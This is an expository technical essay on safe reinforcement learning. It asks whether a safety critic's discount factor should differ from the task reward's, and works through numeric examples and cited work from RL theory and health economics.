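# Choosing the time horizon of safety estimates separately from the horizon of the task

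## Value functions, discount factors and safety critics

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Safe reinforcement learning also aims to keep the agent from falling over, hitting people or doing other damage on the way to the reward. Many methods in this field learn to predict both future reward and future harm. Both predictions usually give less weight to later events, and the designer sets how fast that weight falls. The designer can set a different rate for each prediction, which raises the question of whether the rates should differ and, if so, which prediction should extend further into the future.

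### States, rewards and discounting

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent is in some state (for a walking robot, the position and speed of every joint), takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A value function gives the total reward the agent can expect from a state onwards if it follows a given policy. The version written Q(s, a) gives the expected total if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy after that. An agent with an accurate Q can choose the available action with the highest value.

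The word "total" needs some care, because a task without a fixed end can yield an infinite amount of reward. The usual remedy is a discounted sum:

r₀ + γ_r·r₁ + γ_r²·r₂ + γ_r³·r₃ + …

With a task discount factor γ_r between 0 and 1, a constant reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1−γ_r). This sum is called the effective horizon, and it roughly measures how many steps ahead the value function covers. Rewards at and beyond this horizon still count. At γ_r = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, and a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its weight. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) also gives a stricter measure, the number of steps that hold half of the total weight. This is ln(1/2)/ln γ_r, which is roughly a third shorter than the effective horizon.

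| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Steps holding half the weight | Weight of an event 30 steps away | Weight of an event 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.042 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.740 | 0.366 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.970 | 0.905 |

Changing γ_r alone can reverse a decision. In an example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one branch gives a reward of 10 immediately. The other gives rewards of 0, 50 and −50 in successive steps, so its discounted value is 50γ_r − 50γ_r². This exceeds 10 only when γ_r is between about 0.28 and 0.72. At lower values the agent takes the 10 because the delayed 50 is discounted too heavily, and at higher values because the later loss cancels most of the gain.

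In practice, the discount factor also affects how well the agent learns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trained agents to adjust a search algorithm while it ran. With the plain reward, the standard γ_r of 0.99 was too low for the larger problems. On problems of size 200, raising it to 0.9998 cut the running time from 7.0 to 5.9 (in multiples of the problem size). But when the experimenters shifted the reward by a constant to make the agent explore more, 0.99 gave the best running time of the five values they tried at every problem size, and the agents learned much more slowly at 0.9998. So a designer may pick 0.99 only because training works at that value, without any view about how much the distant future matters.

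### A second value function, for harm

To predict harm, the designer marks certain states as harmful and attaches a cost c to every state: 1 if it is harmful, 0 if not. The episode ends at the first harmful state, so the agent can incur the cost only once. The risk of an action is the expected sum of these costs after it, and a safety critic is a learned function that estimates this risk. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train theirs with the recursion

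Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_c · E[Q(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state, a′ the action the policy takes there, and E the average over everything that may happen in between. The safety discount factor γ_c plays the part that γ_r plays for reward. If the current state is harmful, c is 1, the second term vanishes and the risk is 1. If not, the risk is γ_c times the average risk one step later.

The learner can update its estimates after a single recorded step, without waiting for the episode to finish. It moves the estimate for the earlier state towards γ_c times its current estimate for the later state. Updating one estimate from another in this way is called bootstrapping. In a corridor with certain harm at its end, the critic first learns the value 1 for the end, then γ_c for the place one step before, then γ_c² for the place before that, and so on back to the entrance. The discount shrinks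 the value at each step back, and Srinivasan and colleagues include it to limit how far back the failure signal travels.

Unrolling the recursion shows that Q is the expected value of γ_c^τ, where τ is the number of steps until harm first occurs and futures without harm count as zero. At γ_c = 1, every harmful future counts fully, however late the harm, so Q is the probability that harm ever occurs, as Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues observe in *Recovery RL* (2020).

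A safety critic that learns a plain, undiscounted probability of failure may not converge to the correct answer. For example, suppose a robot can stand still forever in a safe state, so its probability of failure Q is zero. With a safety discount factor of γ_c = 1, the recursion for that state is Q = Q, which any number satisfies, so repeated updates need not converge to zero. With γ_c = 0.99, it becomes Q = 0.99·Q, which only zero satisfies. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) introduces a safety discount factor because the undiscounted recursion is usually not a contraction (an update that converges to a single answer when repeated).

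Suppose that after every step the episode ends with probability 1 − γ_c, regardless of what the agent does. The chance that the episode lasts long enough for harm at step τ to happen is γ_c^τ, which is the weight the recursion gives to that harm. Li and colleagues prove that their discounted value is the probability that no harm occurs before this random stop. The discounted risk, which is one minus that value, is therefore the probability of harm before the random stop rather than over the original episode. At γ_c = 0.9, it is the probability of harm within an episode that lasts ten steps on average.

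For a fixed policy, raising γ_c never lowers the predicted risk, because each γ_c^τ grows with γ_c. With the same policy and threshold, a longer safety horizon therefore never accepts an action that a shorter one refuses. The same isn't true of reward, as the branch with 50 and then −50 showed. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the discounted value of reaching a safe region and finds it positive in the same states as the undiscounted one. By the same reasoning, discounting shrinks a risk but never reduces it to zero, so a perfect critic with a threshold of zero would accept the same actions at any γ_c above zero. Learned critics make errors, though, and at γ_c = 0.9, certain harm 200 steps away has a value below one in a billion, which no neural network will reliably distinguish from zero.

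### One action, two verdicts

Suppose an action leads to harm with probability 0.5, and the harm, if it comes, comes 30 steps later. The undiscounted risk is 0.5. The discounted risk is

- 0.5 × 0.9³⁰ = 0.021 with γ_c = 0.9
- 0.5 × 0.99³⁰ = 0.370 with γ_c = 0.99

A rule that refuses every action with a predicted risk above 0.1 accepts this action in one case and refuses it in the other, even though the environment is the same and each critic estimates its own quantity exactly. The decision changes at a γ_c of about 0.948, an effective horizon of 19 steps.

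The rule permits a harm if it is far enough in the future. With γ_c = 0.9, it permits a harm that has probability 0.5 if the delay exceeds 15 steps, and even a certain harm if the delay is 22 steps or more. With γ_c = 0.99, the limit for a harm that has probability 0.5 rises to 160 steps.

### Constraints, filters and alarms

Designers put a safety critic to work in several ways. One is to make it a constraint during training, and the usual framework for that is the constrained Markov decision process: the agent maximises reward while it keeps an expected cost below a limit. Honari, Soufi Enayati and colleagues (2024), in *Meta SAC-Lag*, write it with separate discount factors from the outset:

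maximise E[Σ γ_r^t · r_t] subject to E[Σ γ_c^t · c_t] ≤ ε

They solve it with a Lagrange multiplier ν, an adjustable weight on risk. The agent maximises Q_r − ν·(Q_c − ε), where Q_r and Q_c are the value functions for reward and harm. The weight rises while the predicted risk is above the limit ε and falls when it is below. The limit applies to an average, and Li and colleagues object that an agent can meet it and still break the safety requirement in particular states.

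*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) treats the limit as a safety budget that the agent uses up as it incurs costs. After every step, the method subtracts the cost from the remaining budget and divides the result by the safety discount factor, so the budget grows when the agent incurs no cost. At a factor of 0.9, an agent that incurs no cost for 30 steps ends up with nearly 24 times its original budget. The paper's notation is easy to misread, because γ_c is the task factor and γ_l is the safety factor.

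A critic can also filter the agent's actions before they reach the environment. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides such a filter into a monitor that scores the situation, a fallback policy, and a rule for when and how the fallback takes over. Srinivasan and colleagues use a very simple rule that gives probability zero to every action whose predicted risk exceeds the threshold and lets the agent choose among the rest. They also use the same critic as a training constraint. Thananjeyan and colleagues hand control to a separate recovery policy trained to reduce the predicted risk.

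Some filters use a finite window instead of discounting. For walking robots, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, train a critic to predict whether the robot will stay up over the next H steps, since a scuffed foot may not cause a fall until several steps later. The window gives full weight to failures inside it and none to later ones. In the 30-step example, a 20-step window would give a risk of zero and a 40-step window the full 0.5.

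The mildest use is an alarm, which warns and leaves the response to a person or another program. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) presents one for general-purpose robot policies. Before the robot moves, the alarm forecasts the outcome of a proposed action and estimates the risk of failure from that forecast. How early an alarm has to come depends on what can still be done to prevent the failure, so *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates alarms together with the interventions they trigger, and measures whether the robot can still recover from its current state.

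### The policy that acts afterwards and the point of no return

A critic's risk estimate holds only for the policy assumed to act from the next step on. *EigenSafe* (2025) defines the probability of staying safe as a function of both the policy and the starting state. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that a critic trained on all of the agent's past behaviour overestimates risk, because the early data come from an untrained policy that often acts unsafely. A cautious action then looks dangerous because reckless ones followed it. They instead train the critic on the behaviour that remains after its own filter has removed the risky actions. *FAITH* (2026) goes further and assumes the safest behaviour it can find. A backup actor supplies a low-harm action for the next step, and the critic scores the current action on the assumption that this one will follow.

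If even the safest continuation ends in harm, the system has passed the point of no return, the last moment at which some available action could still avoid the harm. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state irrecoverable if it is not itself harmful but every sequence of actions from it ends in harm. Their example is a car going too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian. A designer can list the harmful states in advance, but *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) notes that irrecoverable states are hard to identify because they depend on how the system moves. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) adds a time limit to the definition, calling a state k-irrecoverable if harm is sure to follow within k steps whatever the controller does. Thomas and colleagues assume that a single value of k, which they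 call H*, holds for every irrecoverable state. In the car example, H* is the time the car needs to stop.

An example with invented but realistic numbers shows how this bound, the discount factor and the assumed policy interact. A car travels towards a pedestrian at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 2.5 seconds and 25 metres to stop, so the point of no return is 25 metres from the pedestrian. The controller acts 20 times a second, which makes H* 50 steps, and the filter blocks any action with a predicted risk above 0.1.

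With γ_c = 0.9, a critic that assumes full braking from the next step on lets the car cross the 25-metre line, after which a collision is certain, because the collision is still 40 to 50 steps away and its discounted risk is below 0.02. A critic that assumes the car will drive on does slightly better, but the filter still intervenes only at 21 metres, which is too late. With γ_c = 0.99, the critic that assumes braking predicts no risk until the car is about to cross the 25-metre line, and then a risk above 0.6, so the filter intervenes at the right moment. With the critic that assumes the car will drive on, the filter now intervenes at 229 metres, when the driver still has more than ten seconds in which to brake.

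## Reasons for and against giving risk its own horizon

In the braking example, raising γ_c from 0.9 to 0.99 made the filter act before the point of no return instead of after it. This doesn't show that the two discount factors should differ, since the designer could have raised both. Whether they should differ depends on why the designer discounts. A designer can use a discount factor to favor sooner reward, account for the chance that the process ends, keep sums finite, or limit estimation error. Some of these reasons apply to harm much better than others.

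### What a discount factor can stand for

Economists evaluating public policy shrink future costs and benefits by a fixed percentage per year. In *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1981) accepts that an earlier benefit is sometimes worth more because people can reinvest it, but argues that this gives no reason to discount harms that people simply suffer. He gives the example of a policy that causes genetic deformities. If the government will pay compensation, a deformity in twenty years costs less to provide for than one next year, because a smaller sum set aside today will grow to the full amount. The later deformity is still just as bad, and if nobody is going to pay, even the financial reason for discounting it disappears. By the same reasoning, a robot's owner may prefer income today to income next month without having any reason to discount a later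 injury.

Parfit also objects that a discount rate mixes up two claims, that later effects are less likely and that they matter less. A safety critic has the same problem. With γ_c = 0.99, certain harm 100 steps away gets a value of 0.37, and so does a 37% chance of harm right now. A designer who reads 0.37 cannot tell which of these it represents. Parfit would discount for uncertainty directly, and he points out that uncertainty doesn't grow at a constant rate. Some distant predictions are more reliable than near ones. For example, it is easier to predict that a walking robot's battery will be flat next week if nobody charges it than to predict whether the robot will stumble in the next second.

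A real chance that the process ends is different, because it usually affects reward and harm alike. A robot that someone has switched off earns nothing more and walks into nobody. If the robot keeps running with probability s at each step, then s belongs in both factors:

γ_r = s · β_r and γ_c = s · β_c

The β's stand for all the other reasons to discount, and they can differ. In practice s is usually so close to 1 that it explains very little of the discounting. A robot that makes 20 decisions a second and runs for an hour on average has an s of about 0.99999. If s were 0.99, a common discount factor, the robot would run for only five seconds on average. Some harms also outlast the agent. If a robot leaves a gas valve open, switching the robot off does not prevent the explosion, so s should not reduce the weight of that harm at all.

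Reward is the main quantity that needs discounting to keep its sum finite. A harm that ends the episode can happen only once, so its expected count is at most 1 even without discounting. Quantities that recur, such as wear or energy use, can grow without limit, as reward can. The undiscounted recursion used to learn the expected count of episode-ending harms may still fail to converge, even though the count is finite.

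Of the reasons for discounting reward, estimation error applies best to risk. To predict a distant event, a learner has to get many intermediate steps right, and discounting reduces the influence of the later ones. Harm is often rare in the data, so learned estimates of risk may well be less reliable than learned estimates of reward.

### Geibel and Wysotzki's undiscounted risk

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) presents an early method based on the view that risk needs no discount. Its example is a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure passes a limit. The reward is the plant's yield, and Geibel and Wysotzki find it inappropriate to treat an explosion that could kill people as lost yield. A large negative reward would teach the agent to avoid explosions in general, but the operator still wouldn't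 know how probable an explosion was.

They therefore leave risk undiscounted (γ_c = 1), which makes it the probability that the agent ever enters an error state. An error state is their term for a harmful state that ends the episode. Reward has its own discount factor, which may be lower. They then look for the policy with the highest value among those whose risk stays within the threshold ε in every state of interest.

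Their algorithm learns a value function for reward, Q_r, and one for risk, Q_c, and picks the action with the highest

ξ · Q_r − Q_c

where ξ is a weight on reward. It begins with ξ = 0, so at first the agent only minimises risk. If even the resulting policy exceeds the threshold, no policy can meet it. Otherwise the algorithm raises ξ in small steps, starts each new round of learning from the previous estimates, and stops when the risk of some state passes the threshold. The user chooses an acceptable risk and never has to say how much reward a unit of risk is worth.

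Geibel and Wysotzki tried this on a 6×6 grid. The 11 squares in the left column and bottom row are error states. One goal is next to both edges, at column 2, row 2, and the other is in the opposite corner. The agent can move in four directions, but with probability 0.21 it goes in one of the three directions it did not choose. Reaching a goal gives a reward of 1. They set γ_r to 0.9, γ_c to 1 and the threshold to 0.13.

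The minimum-risk policy had a mean value of 0.442 and kept the risk of all 25 harmless squares below the threshold of 0.13. From column 3, row 3, it sends the agent to the far goal, six moves away, instead of the near goal, two moves away. The maximum-value policy, which ignores risk, had a mean value of 0.46, only about 4% higher, and pushed two squares above the threshold. Both squares are next to a dangerous edge and three moves from the near goal. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy between these two, which also kept all 25 squares below the threshold.

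Geibel and Wysotzki warn that learning may oscillate when γ_r is below γ_c. With two different discount factors, the best policy generally does not assign a fixed action to each state, but their algorithm searches only for policies that do, so it can keep switching between them. They guarantee convergence only when the factors are equal. When γ_r is below γ_c, they conjecture that the algorithm converges, possibly to a suboptimal policy, if the agent can never return to a state it has left. The algorithm did settle on the grid, which they attribute to a learning rate that falls towards zero. This is weak reassurance, because a falling learning rate can also make the algorithm settle on a suboptimal policy.

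As a compromise, they suggest learning with a discounted risk, γ_c = γ_r, while keeping a second, undiscounted risk estimate to decide when ξ is too high. Learning then becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state. At ξ = 0.64, the penalty would be 1.56, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal.

On the grid, the compromise produced the same policy as the original algorithm. The experiment shows that a designer can combine a discounted reward with an undiscounted limit on risk, but it gives no evidence that learning from undiscounted risk improves behaviour. The grid is probably too small to show an improvement, since an error state is never more than five moves away. The larger application, a tank that feeds a distillation column for a fixed number of steps, used a discount factor of 1 for both reward and risk.

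The now standard constraint on expected cost allows separate discount factors for reward and safety. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) requires the safety discount factor to be below 1, but adds that the key ideas extend to undiscounted problems.

### Reasons for a longer safety horizon

A 5% chance of hitting someone is still 5% whether the collision would come in one minute or in ten. If a regulator permits a 5% risk per trip, the designer can check compliance only with a risk estimate that gives every part of the trip equal weight, even if the robot's task heavily discounts later deliveries.

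Undiscounted risk is hard to use when a task never ends. A robot with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm at each step will eventually cause harm, and so will one with a 1 in 1,000 chance. Both have an undiscounted risk of 1, so a filter would refuse both, even though one is ten times as dangerous as the other. Discounting with γ_c = 0.99 gives risks of 0.010 and 0.090, which ranks the robots correctly. Measuring risk over a fixed period also ranks them correctly, with risks of 0.095 and 0.63 over 1,000 steps. I think a fixed period is the better solution because the designer can base it on the length of a shift or the life of the machine, neither of which depends on γ_r.

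Another argument for a longer safety horizon is that irreversible harm takes away all the reward the agent would have collected afterwards, as when a robot falls down a staircase. The reward value already includes this loss, though. Geibel and Wysotzki note that entering an error state on their grid is an implicit punishment, because the episode ends and the agent can no longer reach a goal. For an agent that receives a reward of 1 per step with a task discount factor of γ_r = 0.99, a breakdown 100 steps from now removes 37 of the 100 units of discounted future reward. If the agent's own reward is all that is at stake, a longer safety horizon would count this loss twice.

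The argument is much stronger when the harm falls on someone else, since nothing in a delivery robot's reward represents a pedestrian's remaining life. Parfit imagines people who could prevent either a minor catastrophe soon or a major one later, with the same sacrifice. A discount rate can favour preventing the minor one. A filter with a short horizon produces the same error when it steers a robot away from a bump and towards a later fall.

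### Reasons for a shorter one

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, give the best-developed argument for a shorter planning horizon. They distinguish the discount factor the designer uses to judge the result, γ_eval, from the factor the agent uses to plan, γ. Planning with γ = γ_eval is best when the agent has a perfect model of the environment, but if the model is learned from limited data, a lower γ can give a better policy even when judged by γ_eval.

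Their explanation is overfitting, in which a learner fits accidents of its data. At γ = 0, the agent takes whichever action pays most immediately, so only one policy can be optimal, whatever the model predicts. As γ rises, more and more policies could turn out to be optimal under some model, until almost every policy could. An agent with little data then has many ways to pick a policy that looks good only because of errors in the model. With high probability, the loss from planning this way is at most

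(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) · R_max + 2·R_max / (1 − γ)² · √(L / 2n)

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, n is the number of samples for each state and action, and L is a logarithm that grows with the number of policies that could be optimal. The first term is the error from using a shorter horizon than γ_eval requires, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The second term comes from errors in the model and rises with γ. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies 1/(1−γ)² by 100, so keeping the second term constant takes at least 10,000 times as much data.

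To test this, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random decision problems with ten states and two actions, and set γ_eval to 0.99. For each problem they drew 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 short trajectories. The best planning factor averaged well below 0.99 at every size and rose as the data grew. They found the same pattern in a search algorithm that samples possible futures. The algorithm earned the most reward at an intermediate search depth, and the best depth increased with the number of samples.

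These experiments concern only reward, and the result does not transfer to harm unchanged. For risk, the error from a short horizon is always in the unsafe direction. Reward tends to arrive throughout a task, so the first 20 steps often help predict the next 200, but a single late accident may fall entirely outside a short horizon. More importantly, γ_eval stays fixed in this argument, so the designer shortens only the horizon used to find the policy and still judges the policy over the long one. Applied to harm, this is Geibel and Wysotzki's compromise of learning from discounted risk and accepting policies by undiscounted risk.

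Using neural networks adds a further reason to shorten the learning horizon. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, trained simulated robots on six tasks and scored them by undiscounted reward. The robots did best when the value function used a discount factor below 1, although 1 was the theoretically correct choice. Part of the benefit comes from less random variation in the training targets. However, when the experimenters supplied extra sampled transitions, which should reduce that variation, performance with a factor of 1 dropped significantly in four of the six tasks. With a factor of 0.99, the extra samples did almost no damage. Zhang and colleagues infer that values over a longer horizon are also harder for a network to represent. This reason for a short horizon concerns what a network can learn, not how much late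 harm matters, so a better learning method could weaken it.

Accurate short-range predictions don't prove that a longer horizon is safe to use. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model, a learned simulator that an agent uses for planning. Their one-step errors differed by a factor of seven. Lower error meant better planning over short horizons, but over the longer horizon the two most accurate versions did worse than random actions. The versions also differed in how much past input they used, so a comparison of only three can't establish that accuracy itself was responsible. Designers should still test a safety critic over the horizon at which it will be used.

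In a finite problem, every discount factor γ above some value, the Blackwell discount factor, gives the same optimal policies, so lengthening the horizon beyond that point doesn't change the best policy. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) uses this to tighten the first term of the bound, so that shortening the horizon causes no loss while γ stays above that value. However, a safety filter compares estimated risk with a threshold, so it needs a suitable estimate as well as the right policy. A discount factor high enough to find the safest policy can still shrink the estimated risk of a late harm to below the threshold.

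Another argument for a short horizon is that the agent can correct its course later. A filter checks every action, so a robot walking towards a staircase 500 steps away doesn't have to stop now. It can turn at step 490, and blocking it earlier would lose reward without making it safer. This works only while a correction is still possible, so the safety horizon must at least reach from the point of no return to the harm, which takes up to 50 steps in the braking example. That minimum doesn't depend on the task horizon. By this argument, an agent with a task horizon of 10 steps would need a longer safety horizon.

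### Reasons for equal horizons

If γ_r really is the probability that the process continues, γ_c should normally have the same value. But 0.99 is rarely a realistic estimate of that probability, as the example of the five-second robot showed. A designer who chose 0.99 to make training work has no reason to copy it into the safety critic.

A more practical reason to use equal discount factors is that they make optimisation easier. With equal factors, ξ·Q_r − Q_c is the value function of a single reward, ξ·r − c, so standard algorithms apply, a fixed choice of action for each state is optimal, and in finite problems Geibel and Wysotzki's convergence guarantee holds. Their compromise requires an extra, undiscounted estimate of risk, which they do not consider a major problem, so a designer can keep most of this simplicity and still test policies against the full risk. However, training then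 produces only policies that are optimal for some weight on discounted risk, and these may not include the best policy that meets the limit on undiscounted risk.

### Lives and money in health economics

Health economists have a much older version of this dispute, with money in place of reward and lives in place of harm. Keeler and Cretin (1983), in *Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects*, argue that money and lives need the same discount rate. Suppose a screening programme costs 1 million and saves ten lives, whenever it starts, and an analyst discounts money at 3% a year but doesn't discount lives. The programme costs 100,000 per life if it starts today. If it starts in 24 years, the present value of the cost is about half as large but the ten lives still count in full, so the cost per life falls to about 49,000. Each further year of delay lowers it again, so the analyst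 never has a reason to begin. Keeler and Cretin show that if benefits aren't discounted, delay always improves a programme, as long as the ability to save lives doesn't decline too quickly.

The main answer is that the argument relies on a constant money value of health. John, Koerber and Schad (2019), in *Differential discounting in the economic evaluation of healthcare programs*, explain that analysts usually count health in units such as quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by their quality), and a society that grows richer may value each unit more. If that value grows by g per year, the right discount rate for health is the rate for money minus g. Equivalently, the analyst could raise the value of future health by g per year and discount it at the same rate as money. They estimate g to be between 0.3% and 1.5% for Germany. Gravelle and Smith (2001), in *Discounting for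 health effects in cost–benefit and cost‐effectiveness analysis*, also defend a lower rate for health when its value is rising, and deny that the postponement paradox is relevant to the choice of rate.

This answer supports a lower discount rate for health more clearly than a rate of zero. *Contributions of decision science to ethical priority-setting in climate and health research* reports that the Netherlands discounts costs at 4% and health at 1.5%. At those rates, a programme whose benefits are worth more than about 2.6 times its cost should start at once, because a year's delay loses more in health than it saves in money. If the rate for health is zero, delay still saves money but loses no health value, so the paradox returns.

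According to *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, international guidelines commonly recommend discounting both costs and health at 3%, and some economists think the paradox has little practical significance. In *Methods for the Economic Evaluation of Health Care Interventions for Priority Setting*, the World Health Organization's WHO-CHOICE programme discounts costs at 3% but presents results with health discounted at both 0% and 3%, citing a lack of consensus.

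A learning agent can postpone safety in the same way. Suppose a robot with a worn brake has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident at every step until it stops for a repair, which loses it 1 unit of reward. The designer sets the penalty for an accident at 50 units, discounts reward by γ_r = 0.99 per step, and leaves risk undiscounted (γ_c = 1). Repairing now carries a penalty of 1. Repairing one step later carries a penalty of 0.99 plus 0.005 for the added risk, or 0.995, so the robot waits. It faces the same comparison at every step and keeps waiting, and after 10,000 steps the probability of an accident has reached 63%.

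Giving harm the same discount factor as the task doesn't help this robot. With γ_c = 0.99, the discounted risk of never repairing the brake is 0.0098, which counts as a loss of 0.49 units. The repair is a larger loss, so the best policy is never to make it. Keeler and Cretin's paradox is a good reason to check what an agent with two discount factors will postpone, but it does little to support giving harm the task's discount factor.

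### Planning without discounting

Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, think discounting itself is the problem. They call it "a kind of mathematical hack" that may suit financial markets but is dangerous in robotics, where costs such as time and energy are physical quantities. They argue that designers should minimise these costs, which they call truecost, without a discount factor that changes their relative size.

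Georgiev and colleagues prove that discounting can make an agent avoid a goal it could reach, and illustrate this with six positions in a row, numbered 0 to 5. The agent starts at 0, the goal is at 5, and each move from position x adds a penalty of x + 1. Walking to the goal adds 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, and there are no penalties after that. The agent can also push against the wall at 0 forever, which adds 1 per step, so the total is infinite. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the total is 10 for staying at the wall and 11.43 for walking to the goal, so the agent stays. At 0.95 the totals are 20 and 13.11, so it walks. The decision changes at a factor of about 0.916. A designer could avoid the problem by choosing a factor close to 1, but Georgiev and colleagues object that this is still a heuristic, with no guarantee of success.

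For tasks with a goal, they propose an action that ends the task at the goal, after which no more harm, time or energy accumulates. The totals are then finite without discounting. Geibel and Wysotzki's tank, with its fixed number of steps and a discount factor of 1 for both criteria, already fits this approach. The approach does not remove the estimation problem that Jiang and colleagues describe, because a designer who does not think later outcomes matter less may still need discounting to learn from limited data.

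For tasks that never end, Georgiev and colleagues suggest minimising the average cost per step. This works for energy use, wear, and accidents that recur after each restart. It fails for harms that can happen only once. A robot that kills someone on its first day would score the same as one that never hurts anybody, because a single accident adds nothing to an average over endless steps.

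## Optimal behaviour under two discount factors

If a designer discounts reward and harm by different factors, the best action in a given state can depend on how long the agent has been running, even if the agent knows its environment perfectly. An agent that makes a plan and keeps to it can also behave very differently from one that reconsiders at every step.

### Why the clock starts to matter

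With a single discount factor γ, the rewards from step t onwards have the weights γ^t, γ^(t+1), γ^(t+2) and so on, which are the weights from step 0 multiplied by γ^t. Multiplying the value of every option by the same positive number doesn't change which one is best, so an agent that returns to a state after 500 steps should do what it did there the first time. Carmon and Shwartz (2008), in *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting*, recall the standard result that such a problem has an optimal policy that is stationary (depends only on the current state, not on the time) and deterministic (never randomises).

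Now let the agent maximise discounted reward minus w times discounted harm, where w is a fixed weight. Write V_r and V_c for the discounted reward and harm counted afresh from step t. Seen from step 0, everything from step t onwards is worth

γ_r^t · V_r − w · γ_c^t · V_c = γ_r^t · [V_r − w · (γ_c/γ_r)^t · V_c]

The factor γ_r^t in front does not affect the choice, but the weight on harm changes from w to w·(γ_c/γ_r)^t. Over time, this weight shrinks towards zero if γ_c is below γ_r and grows without limit if γ_c is above γ_r.

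### A one-state example

Consider a robot that is always in the same state. At each step it can take a shortcut, which earns a reward of 1 and scrapes a wall, or the ordinary route, which earns nothing and does no damage. A scrape has a cost of 1 and doesn't end the episode. The robot's choice at one step doesn't affect its later options, so it can decide each step separately. The shortcut at step t is worth taking if γ_r^t is greater than w·γ_c^t.

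With γ_r = 0.99, γ_c = 0.9 and w = 10, that condition becomes 1.1^t > 10. Since 1.1^24 is 9.8 and 1.1^25 is 10.8, the plan made at step 0 is safe for steps 0 to 24 and risky from step 25 on. A scrape at step 25 does as much damage as one at step 0, but discounting has reduced its weight more than the reward's.

Swapping the factors and setting w = 0.1 reverses the plan. The robot now takes the shortcut only while 1.1^t < 10, which is at steps 0 to 24.

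No stationary policy, meaning one that doesn't depend on the time step, can match either plan. With the first settings, always taking the shortcut gives 100 units of discounted reward and 10 × 10 = 100 units of weighted harm, for a net value of 0. Never taking it, or taking it with any fixed probability, also gives 0. The plan that switches at step 25 gives 70.6. With the swapped settings, every stationary policy again gives 0, and the plan for those settings gives 7.1.

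The effect is much smaller when the discount factors are close. With γ_r = 0.99, γ_c = 0.985 and w = 10, the plan stays safe until step 455, when a unit of reward has only 1% of its original weight. Switching to the shortcut then adds 0.35 to the value of never taking it.

### The eventual switch to a fixed rule

Feinberg and Shwartz (1994), in *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria*, develop the general theory for sums of discounted rewards with different factors. They show that stationary policies, even randomised ones, can fall short of the optimum by a fixed amount, as they do for the robot. But if there are finitely many states and actions, there is an optimal policy that is deterministic, depends only on the current state and the time, and becomes stationary from some step N onwards.

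*Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions* (Carmon, 2007) reviews the proof. The proof starts with the objective that has the longest horizon, meaning the discount factor closest to 1, and finds the smallest loss that a single wrong action can cause in it. The other objectives are discounted faster, so after enough steps everything still at stake in them is worth less than this loss. From then on, an optimal policy can use only actions that are best for the longest-horizon objective. If several actions tie, the policy chooses among them using the objective with the next-longest horizon.

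For the robot with γ_r = 0.99, γ_c = 0.9 and w = 10, reward has the longer horizon, and skipping one shortcut loses 1 unit of it. At most 100 units of weighted harm are at stake at step 0, and this maximum shrinks by a factor of 1.1 per step relative to reward. It falls below 1 unit at step 49, so the proof guarantees a fixed rule from that step on. The actual switch comes earlier, at step 25, because the proof allows for a single action that affects all future harm, and no action in this example does that.

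Once N is known, an algorithm can determine the late behaviour first and then work backwards to step 0. Carmon points out that N becomes very large when two actions are almost equally good for the longest-horizon objective, because the smallest loss is then close to zero. With infinitely many states or actions, as for a robot with continuous joint angles, there may be no smallest loss and therefore no finite N. Even then, a policy that becomes stationary can come as close to the optimum as the designer likes.

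These results require every discount factor to be below 1. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (Savas, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) combines a discounted cost with an undiscounted requirement to reach a target with the highest possible probability. In its example, the agent can wait at no cost or move to the target at a cost of 1. If it moves with probability δ > 0 at each step, it is certain to arrive eventually, and its expected cost is δ/(1 − γ(1 − δ)). At γ = 0.99, this is 0.50 for δ = 0.01 and 0.09 for δ = 0.001. Reducing δ always lowers the cost, but at δ = 0 the agent never arrives, so no policy is optimal. Savas and colleagues prove that stationary policies can always get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible cost. This doesn't help much if a designer wants a robot to return to its charger, because the closer the policy gets to that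 cost, the longer the robot stays away.

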